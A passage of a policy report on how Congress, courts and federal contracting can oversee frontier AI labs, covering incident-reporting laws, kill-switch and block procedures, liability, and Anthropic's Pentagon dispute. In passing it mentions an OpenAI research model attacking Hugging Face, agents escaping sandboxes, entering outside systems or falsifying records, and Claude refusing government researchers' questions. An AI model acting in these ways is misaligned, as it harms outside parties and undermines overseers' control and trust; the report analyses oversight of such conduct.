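California's August hearing was more modest but still useful, because an official had to explain in public why the state's law had not applied. Later that month OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported. OpenAI had opposed a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Its author, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the attack.

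### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections. Lau and colleagues put the margins at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In January, Democrats will take over the committees and will be able to issue subpoenas without the president's signature. Democrats and outside groups have signalled that they want to examine chip exports, federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance, and how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Hawley will lose his chairmanship, so a Democrat will decide whether his inquiry continues.

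Democrats have not decided who will lead this work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdiction. A select committee could hire specialists and investigate all aspects of an incident, including those that now fall under different committees. But it would take time to set up, and the existing committees already know the agencies they oversee.

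More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly and inform Congress. A caucus can't issue subpoenas, so it will depend on what its members' contacts are willing to reveal.

Passing laws will be harder than holding hearings. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. President Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

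Some bills, including the AI Kill Switch Act, have Republican support. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency can protect the public. In its survey of these proposals, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects openings for bipartisan bills but considers their scope and timing uncertain. Spending bills may offer another route, because the president needs them too. Democrats could use one to give CAISI more staff or require it to report to Congress.

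### Should federal law displace state law?

Any federal AI law will have to settle whether to preempt, or override, state laws on the same matter. Supporters of preemption argue that a lab sells the same model in every state, so 50 sets of rules would add cost without making the model much safer. They also argue that the strictest state could end up regulating the whole country, including people who can't vote there, and that states have less technical expertise and less access to intelligence about foreign threats than the federal government. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who opposed SB 1047, still says regulation belongs at the federal level.

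Opponents reply that Congress has passed no comprehensive law to replace state laws. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted in July that lawmakers had not agreed on a federal framework. If Congress replaced state laws with a weak federal one, it could remove some of the few duties that labs now have. States can also improve on one another's laws, as New York did by shortening California's deadline, and their attorneys general can enforce the rules when federal officials are unwilling to.

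State laws still conflict little, at least on incident reporting. Arnold and Llerena point out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical incident identically, so a lab could satisfy all three by meeting the shortest deadline. California and New York can also let labs follow a federal reporting rule instead, if it is at least about as strict. But the differences may grow, because in November Democrats won full control of six more state governments, and many of their candidates had promised to act on technology.

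A federal minimum that states can exceed is better for reports, and the rewritten FRONTIER Act takes this approach. Emergency orders need a single authority, because two states could give a lab contradictory instructions about a model that serves the whole country.

### Expertise, secrecy and money

Congress has few staff who could understand a lab's records. METR's specialists needed AI agents to get through the material OpenAI gave them, and a committee would probably struggle more. Congress used to have its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, but it stopped funding the office in 1995.

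Some of the evidence is classified, including the test that determines which models the June executive order covers. Members of Congress can see classified material, but many of their staff can't, and neither may describe it in public. Outsiders would have to trust the committee's conclusions, much as they have to trust OpenAI's confidential safety committee.

Campaign money from lab employees complicates oversight too. Mission Local reported that Wiener, who won a seat in Congress in November, had benefited from hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from Anthropic and OpenAI employees. The donations don't prove that labs can buy leniency, since Wiener wrote the state's main AI safety law. Still, a member may find it awkward to subpoena a company whose employees helped pay for the campaign, and rival labs could reasonably question a law that suited the donors' employer.

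Lawmakers may also lose interest before they finish. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but the Associated Press found that Congress had done little to follow up.

### What legislative oversight would need

Reporting laws should cover near misses that staff can recognise without a legal debate. A law could require labs to report whenever an agent escapes its sandbox, enters an outside system without permission or falsifies its records. California's emergency office fairly points out that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. To keep the number of reports manageable, labs could send a short notice of serious events within 72 hours and a fuller account later, and group minor events in a quarterly report. California's legislature would have to make this change itself,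 because the yearly review required by SB 53 covers the definitions of models and developers but not of incidents.

The agency should then have to send serious reports, with the lab's name, to designated members of both parties within a week. Those members would need a few permanent technical staff with security clearances, who could also receive warnings from employees. Everyone who works on a lab's models, including contractors, should be protected when they report to these staff, even if no law has been broken.

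Congress could fix the AI Kill Switch Act without changing its basic design. The Act could cover tests that affect outside systems, limit how long an order lasts and require labs to practise a shutdown. Fines for defying an order should be a percentage of revenue, so that they rise as the labs grow.

Committees should also issue subpoenas sooner when a company misses a deadline. Investigators need the original logs, but the AI Kill Switch Act would require a lab to preserve its records only after a federal order. If labs had to preserve records from the moment staff discovered an incident, a committee could still examine them even if winning access took months.

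## Oversight by courts

Once somebody brings a case, a court can order a lab to stop what it is doing or make it pay for the damage. A congressional committee can do neither, though it can expose what the lab did. Judges could make a lab compensate the people it harms, hold it to its stated mission, or decide whether the government may block a model. Each of these requires a different kind of lawsuit, and a court that does one well may be poorly placed to do another.

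Federal judges are more independent than any of the overseers described so far. They keep their jobs for life, and they have no use for a model that is good at hacking. They also have to hear both sides, and they usually give reasons for their decisions. But they have few technical staff, and they can't open an inquiry when they read about an incident in the news.

### The Senate's duty of care

In September 2026 three senators were negotiating a bill that would have given courts a role in blocking releases. They were John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the lead Democrat in the talks. According to WLRN, the bill was a revision of one that Thune and Klobuchar introduced in 2023. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that the senators might introduce the revised bill the following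 week.

Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* describes a bill that would create a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators also wanted to let the government block models it considered unsafe and let labs challenge a block in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on some of these risks, such as a model that helps someone design a nuclear or biological weapon.

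A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the Commerce Secretary could ask a lab to prove it was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not find out what would count as reasonable. Without a definition, a lab would learn what the duty required only when the Secretary or a judge said it had fallen short.

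The talks had stalled by the end of the month. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Cruz as saying that the committee could now take up the bill only in the lame-duck session after the election. By November he hoped for agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. He will no longer chair the committee then, and its top Democrat, Maria Cantwell, has published her own framework. President Trump has said that existing powers are enough, which suggests he might veto such a bill.

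### Permission before a block, or review afterwards

It is unclear from the reports on the Senate talks whether the government would need a judge's permission to block a model, or could block it first and defend the decision later if the lab sued.

American antitrust law uses the first approach. Officials who want to stop a merger have to ask a judge for an injunction and prove their case. Under a similar rule for AI, officials would bring their test results to court, the lab would respond, and a model already on sale would stay available until the judge ruled. An unreleased model would need a short waiting period so that the lab couldn't release it before the hearing.

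The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the second approach. Before issuing a provisional order to suspend a model, the Commerce Secretary must give the lab notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The table compares this bill with a system requiring a judge's permission.

| Question | A judge must approve the block | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
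| Who has to prove the case? | The government | The Secretary, at a Commerce Department hearing; in court, the lab has to show that the order was unlawful or unreasonable |
| How fast is it? | As fast as the statute requires | The Secretary decides within 30 days of a hearing request; the court sets a schedule within 10 days of a suit but has no fixed date for ruling |
| Can the lab see secret evidence? | Only if the statute or the judge allows it | The Secretary must share everything the order relied on |
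| Who gives technical advice? | Experts for each side, and any the judge appoints | Mainly Commerce's own officials |
| Is the model available meanwhile? | Yes, if it is already on sale | No, unless the Secretary or the court lifts the order |

Under the bill, with one exception, no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary replaces it with a final one. If a lab requests a hearing on the day it receives an order, and the Secretary takes the full 30 days and then immediately issues a final order, the lab can sue on day 30, and the court might not set a schedule until day 40. Commerce's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar one under this bill could end before any judge reviewed it.

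If the Secretary never issues a final order, the provisional one expires within 45 days, and the lab may never get a ruling on whether that order was lawful. The median frontier model holds first place for only about 49 days, so the order could still take away most of the lab's lead. The bill bars the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order on the same matter unless the facts have materially changed.

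When a judge reviews a final order, the judge decides whether the Secretary acted lawfully and had sensible reasons, and may have to uphold an order despite disagreeing with it. Judges normally defer to agencies this way on technical questions, but here it means that the evidence is fully weighed only at a hearing run by the department that issued the order.

Requiring a court's permission to block a model has the opposite weakness, because a dangerous model stays available until the judge rules. Suppose the ruling takes 14 days and the model earns $10 million a day. Blocking it for that period would cost $140 million. If the model could cause $20 billion of damage before the ruling, blocking it is worth the cost once the chance of that damage exceeds 0.7% ($140 million / $20 billion). Officials could easily have reason to fear a risk that large well before they could prove the model was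 dangerous.

Surveillance law offers a compromise. In an emergency, the attorney general can order wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent, but must apply to a special court within seven days. An AI law could let officials block a model immediately, then require them to persuade a judge within a week. The surveillance court usually hears only from the government and approves most applications, partly because nobody can tell the suspect about the hearing. A lab would already know that its model was blocked, so it could attend the hearing and contest the block.

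Either approach mainly restrains a government that blocks too many models. If officials approve a dangerous model or never examine it, the lab has no reason to sue, and members of the public would struggle to show that the decision injured them personally. American courts are also reluctant to order an agency to act when the law leaves that choice to the agency.

### Free speech and fair procedure

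Some labs would argue that compulsory review violates the First Amendment. American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraint, which means requiring official permission before publication. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption source code was a prior restraint, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Developers who publish a model's weights could make a similar argument. That argument would be harder to make for a lab that only sells access to a model on its own servers, though the lab could still argue that the model's answers are speech its customers have a right to receive.

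Supporters of review can reply that it concerns what a model does. People don't read model weights for opinions, and breaking into a computer is not protected speech just because software does it by producing text. This reply is strongest for a review of hacking, weapons or loss of control. It would be much weaker if officials could also delay a model because they thought its answers were politically biased, so a narrow list of dangers would help a statute survive in court. Congress already considers this problem when drafting AI rules. In April, staff working on a bill about children's use of chatbots said they wanted one that courts would not strike down on First Amendment grounds, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026).

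Even if a model counts as speech, some form of review might be lawful. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing law but explained what an acceptable one would need. The censor had to bear the burden of proof and go to court quickly, and the court had to decide promptly. A seven-day rule would come much closer to this standard than the FRONTIER Act, which can keep a lab out of court for a month or more.

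The due-process objection is that the government should not take away a company's business without telling it why and letting it answer. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic gave no reason for the restrictions. Courts let officials act first in a real emergency, and in 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize and destroy food the city considered rotten before holding a hearing. But the owner must be able to contest the decision afterwards, and each week of delay matters more for a model that could lose its lead in seven weeks.

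Secret evidence is harder to deal with. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that a Chinese-owned company, ordered to give up wind farms near a Navy site, had a right to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, but the ruling did not give it access to the classified evidence. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act's clause on sharing evidence makes no exception for classified material. Officials might therefore leave their best evidence out of the case or use a different law that lets them keep it secret.

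### Making a lab pay for harm

A lawsuit for damages usually begins after the harm has happened. In a negligence claim, the injured party has to prove that the lab failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury, but does not have to prove that the lab meant any harm. Hugging Face, for example, could point out that OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks and still restarted the cyber tests.

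Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. American courts apply it to defective products and to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. A product claim would fit the Hugging Face attack poorly, because OpenAI had never sold the research model that did most of the damage. Hugging Face could argue that running such agents is an unusually dangerous activity, but it is hard to predict whether a judge would agree.

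Several proposals would make these cases easier to bring. A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March would expose developers to both kinds of claim, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). The draft covers financial and psychological harm as well as physical injury. If a developer and a business using its model were both at fault, the victim could collect the full amount from either. Crowell & Moring describe two other bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let victims of hacking sue the developers and operators of AI agents. In October a House Democrat proposed another draft to help people harmed by AI sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

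A civil claimant must still prove that the model caused the harm, normally by showing that this is more likely than not. Suppose a terrorist group has a 2% chance of carrying out an attack without a model's help and a 3% chance with it. If the attack happens, there is only a one-in-three chance that the model made the difference ((3 − 2)/3), so the victims would lose. The lab would pay nothing even though its model had raised the risk by half. Strict liability would not change this, because the victims would still have to prove causation.

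Records of the attackers' conversations with the model could make the case much stronger. The lab holds those records, so the claimant needs a court order to see them, and the lab may have deleted them by then. If the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer would have no records.

Liability is also limited by the lab's ability to pay. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, and the lab could pay at most $200 billion before going bankrupt. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the lab's expected payout is only $2 billion. If its leaders thought only about lawsuits, they would refuse to spend $3 billion on a safeguard that removed the whole risk. Liability therefore works better for stolen databases and faulty medical advice than for the catastrophes that worry safety researchers most.

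Victims could not easily recover the rest from the lab's auditor. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would protect licensed auditors from nearly all claims after a catastrophe. The only exception covers death or serious physical injury caused by an auditor's wilful misconduct, so a company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack would have no claim against the auditor.

The Senate's duty of care would partly avoid these problems, because the government could demand proof of reasonable precautions before anyone was hurt, without having to show that a model had caused a particular loss. The published reports on the talks do not say whether injured people could also sue under the new duty.

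### Who can enforce a lab's mission

Few people can sue to enforce the duty of OpenAI's and Anthropic's directors to balance profit against a public purpose. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the company's public benefit. Someone harmed by a model can still sue for the injury, but not for the directors' failure to pursue the public purpose.

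Section 367 leaves enforcement to shareholders who, individually or together, own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% of outstanding shares or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

For a company worth $1.4 trillion, the 2% of shares needed to sue would cost $28 billion. If the company is listed, a group of shareholders needs only $2 million of stock. While OpenAI is private, only its Foundation, Microsoft and perhaps a few other large investors can meet the requirement, and most of them have little reason to sue. A listing would make it possible for pension funds, activist groups and many employees to sue as well.

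Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Its shares opened at $111.50 in November, and at that price $2 million buys about 18,000 of them. On a plain reading of section 367, an activist with that many ordinary shares could sue the directors over the company's mission. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects several of those directors but may not qualify to sue, because its single Class T share is far less than 2% of the company and has no market value.

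Winning is much harder than getting into court. A director's balancing decision is lawful if the director was informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve. Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict. A judge would therefore probably uphold a risky release if the directors had read the safety reports and discussed them. A shareholder would have a better case if the directors had never asked for the reports. So the law may do more to make directors study a danger than act on it.

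Shareholders get some evidence from a statement the company must send them at least every two years, covering its public-benefit objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, and how well it has done. But the board writes those standards, and a statement every two years is infrequent for a lab that releases several models a year.

OpenAI's directors are also bound by the stricter safety promises that California and Delaware obtained, and the two states' attorneys general can enforce those promises without owning stock.

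### Musk's suit against OpenAI

In early 2024, Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, as a donor trying to enforce the organisation's mission. He had helped found OpenAI and given it $38 million. He claimed that the defendants had "stole[n] a charity" and unfairly enriched themselves by adding a for-profit business. He asked the court to return more than $130 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

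The case went to trial in Oakland, California. On 18 May 2026, after about 90 minutes of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of a charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. Musk said he would appeal. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that a separate question was still unresolved, namely whether OpenAI and Microsoft broke antitrust law when they raised money.

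Musk was right that the jury had not decided whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. The verdict also didn't settle standing, the question of who is entitled to bring such a case, so neither OpenAI nor another donor can cite it to show whether donors may enforce a charity's purpose. It has little bearing on section 367, which applies to shareholders who want directors to balance profit and purpose.

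The case does show how hard it is to choose when to sue. A company usually drifts from its mission gradually, so a plaintiff may not have enough evidence until after the deadline to sue has passed. Musk testified that suspecting someone might steal your car is different from knowing they have stolen it, and that he would have sued sooner if he had believed the theft had already happened.

Enforcing a mission in court is also expensive. Few donors to an ordinary charity could pay for a month-long trial like the one between Musk and OpenAI. Musk could, but he had founded a rival lab, xAI, and OpenAI's lawyers called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Even when a rival has a valid claim, the judge has to separate the public complaint from the commercial one.

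Even so, the suit gave the public information it could not get elsewhere. The parties had to produce private emails, texts and Brockman's diaries, and Zico Kolter had to testify about OpenAI's safety committee. A lab that expects this kind of exposure has a reason to behave well even if it thinks it would win in court.

### What courts would need

Congress could let officials block a model at once but require them to apply to a judge within a week. The judge would then have another week to confirm, narrow or end the order. Congress would only have to make court review happen sooner, because the FRONTIER Act already sends its cases to a single federal court in Washington, which would help judges there build up experience.

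Those judges would need technical advisers who work for neither side. Federal judges can already appoint their own experts, but finding a qualified one could take most of a two-week deadline. The court could keep a list of experts who have security clearances and have disclosed their ties to labs. Each lab's lawyers would also need clearances to challenge classified evidence. The judge could give the lab's leaders an unclassified summary of that evidence, detailed enough for them to respond to.

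Someone should also be able to sue when the government fails to act. A statute could let state attorneys general ask a judge to enforce a review deadline or order a test that the law requires. The judge would decide only whether officials had done the review, which is much easier than deciding whether the model is safe.

Liability would deter labs more if they had to carry insurance against large losses, as nuclear plant operators do. Insurers would then want to inspect a lab's safeguards before setting a price. But insurers might refuse to cover the worst risks, and even a large policy would not pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, so insurance could not replace the power to block a model. Congress could also require labs to keep records of how their models were used. If a lab destroyed those records, a court could presume that its model caused the harm unless the lab proved otherwise.

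Delaware could amend section 367 to give any body that elects a public benefit corporation's directors the right to sue, however little stock it owns. Anthropic could give its trustees a similar right by contract without waiting for the state. The trustees would also need legal funding that the company's managers could not withhold.

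## Limits on what a government may demand of a lab

Most of the lawsuits described so far aim to restrain a lab, but in March 2026 Anthropic sued to restrain the government. The Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic had refused to allow two uses. The government had then tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and every business that works with the military. One court has since struck down most of that punishment, and another has upheld part of it.

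### Two uses Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The fullest public account of how the relationship broke down is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August. In 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. By January 2026 the usage policy for Claude Gov allowed offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

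Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not change or shut down a model already running on Pentagon systems. The Pentagon seemed content with the arrangement. While the limits were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

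In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace the restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary), ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He defended the limit on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

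Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access it wanted.

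According to the radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that month that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Both sides claimed to oppose much the same uses, but they disagreed about whether a supplier could write its own prohibition into the contract.

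### The blacklisting

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth then posted a directive for his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no business working with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred all military contractors, including a caterer at a naval base, from buying a Claude subscription.

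The Pentagon completed the paperwork on 3 March, making separate designations under two procurement laws. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei about a possible contract and said they were "very close". Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it.

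### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in California on 9 March, and Lin suspended the measures 17 days later. In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

One designation relied on section 3252 of the military procurement code, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that Congress wrote it for covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and that openly insisting on a contract term is not covert. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued that the company might poison a future version. But the Pentagon tests each version before using it, and the government conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than other AI models.

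Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Michael had written that the risk grew partly because the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth weakened his own case by threatening to use the Defense Production Act, because he was treating the company as essential to national security days before he labelled it a danger. Lin found that the government had also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand.

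Anthropic lost its separate argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

### The Washington ruling

Anthropic had to challenge the other designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April, three judges refused to suspend the designation. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

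This designation rested on section 4713 of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the section refers to "any person", while the law in the California case refers to an "adversary". The majority concluded that a supplier could be a risk without meaning any harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought both laws required malice.

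| Issue | Section 3252, California | Section 4713, D.C. Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did skipping required procedures matter? | Yes | No, because the result would have been the same |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld |

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on two incidents: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would violate its terms. Both look less serious in Lin's account. The researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, were using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the other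 case, an Anthropic executive questioned how the military was using Claude, but Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

The majority's reading of "any person" is plausible, but it leaves few limits on the power. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court considered it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it. Every AI lab trains and updates its models. The finding on motive is also open to doubt. Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract, which supports the majority, but Michael's own memo cited the company's behaviour in the press as a reason to distrust it.

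On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes Anthropic's complaint that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

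For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts and order contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business. According to Mondaq, contractors have no general duty to remove Claude until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement ruled out using them for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. The contract language OpenAI published relied heavily on existing rules. That language prohibited the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against intentionally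 using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic wanted its two prohibitions to apply even to uses the law allowed. OpenAI's weapons clause mostly commits the Pentagon to follow its existing rules, which can change. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump ordered the Pentagon in June to update its main policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so a looser policy would not loosen the contract. If a court read the clause differently, the Pentagon could weaken the restriction by changing its policy, without asking OpenAI.

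OpenAI kept more technical control than Anthropic had. It said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety systems and keep cleared employees involved. Software that can refuse a task may stop some abuses that a written promise would not, though Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. OpenAI's control could also expose it to the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, because a supplier that controls a running model has more power to disrupt an operation than Anthropic did.

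### Should a vendor decide?

The government's best argument is about democracy, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A lab whose leaders opposed a war could restrict its models and interfere with a policy that elected officials had lawfully chosen. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

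Commanders also need equipment they can count on. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. No officer should have to call a supplier during a missile attack. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, Amodei has said that the two restrictions concern broad areas of use, "and not operational decision-making". That fairly describes a fixed ban, but granting exceptions case by case would have drawn the company into operational decisions.

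Anthropic can answer that it was declining to sell something, as companies often do. The Pentagon could have bought from one of its other suppliers. Members of Congress are elected officials too, and they have never voted on whether agencies may use AI to watch the whole population.

Much of the surveillance dispute is about the word "lawful". American agencies can buy some personal data, including location records, from commercial brokers without a warrant. People used to have some protection because such data took a long time to study. If an analyst needs an hour to profile one person, profiling 260 million adults would take 130,000 analysts a full year. If an AI system could produce each profile for 10 cents, the whole job would cost $26 million. These figures are illustrative, but they show how AI could turn a search that is tolerable for one suspect into mass surveillance without any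 change in the law.

Courts are adapting some of the old rules. In *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled in June that police conduct a search under the Fourth Amendment when they compel Google to provide location data for phones near a crime scene. But that case was about compelled data, so the law on data that agencies buy remains uncertain.

The government is right that a supplier should not approve individual operations, but the law does have a gap, as Anthropic argues. Congress should fill it, because an agreement with one company leaves the government free to use another company's model for the same purpose.

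### Choosing another supplier

The simplest way for the government to pressure a lab is to buy from another supplier. It has broad freedom to choose suppliers and contract terms, but it must follow its rules on competition and normally give a contractor notice and a chance to respond before barring it from federal work. The Supreme Court has held that officials generally may not end a contract to punish a contractor's speech. A company can challenge violations of these limits by protesting a contract award or suing.

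Losing one contract would barely hurt a large lab. Anthropic's $200 million agreement averages $100 million a year, about 0.15% of revenue for a lab that earns $65 billion a year. A similar loss could put a startup out of business. Hegseth's January order is more powerful than the loss of any single contract because it puts every supplier under the same pressure.

### Designating a supply-chain risk

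A designation does more damage because it affects a lab's customers. The lab can challenge it in court, and section 3252 requires the Pentagon to explain to congressional committees why milder measures would not work, but Hegseth's notices did not include that explanation. Americans who might face surveillance if a lab gave in have no role in the process.

The D.C. Circuit's decision makes the threat of designation more credible. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that officials could now use section 4713 against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. A lab considering a similar restriction has to weigh the value of the contract against the harm a designation would cause. Some will give in before the government threatens them, and the public may never learn of it.

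### Compelling work under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept certain defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders. Congress wrote it with supplies such as steel in mind, so it is unclear how far it applies to an AI model's terms of use.

The Act's regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale". Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could reply that Anthropic had already relaxed the policy for the Pentagon, so its terms were negotiable. The regulations also let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. Anthropic would have a stronger case on this ground if the Pentagon wanted it to retrain Claude to do things it now refuses than if the Pentagon only wanted to remove a clause from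 a contract.

The company could raise these defences in court. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no law authorised the seizure. A lab would have a harder case, because the president could point to an Act of Congress. But most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and legislators could use a renewal to exclude orders that remove safety restrictions.

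Hegseth did not carry out his threat in February. It would have mattered most for future models, because Anthropic could not switch off the models the Pentagon already had.

### Buying a stake

The government can also become a shareholder. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, paying mostly with grants it had already promised to the company. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

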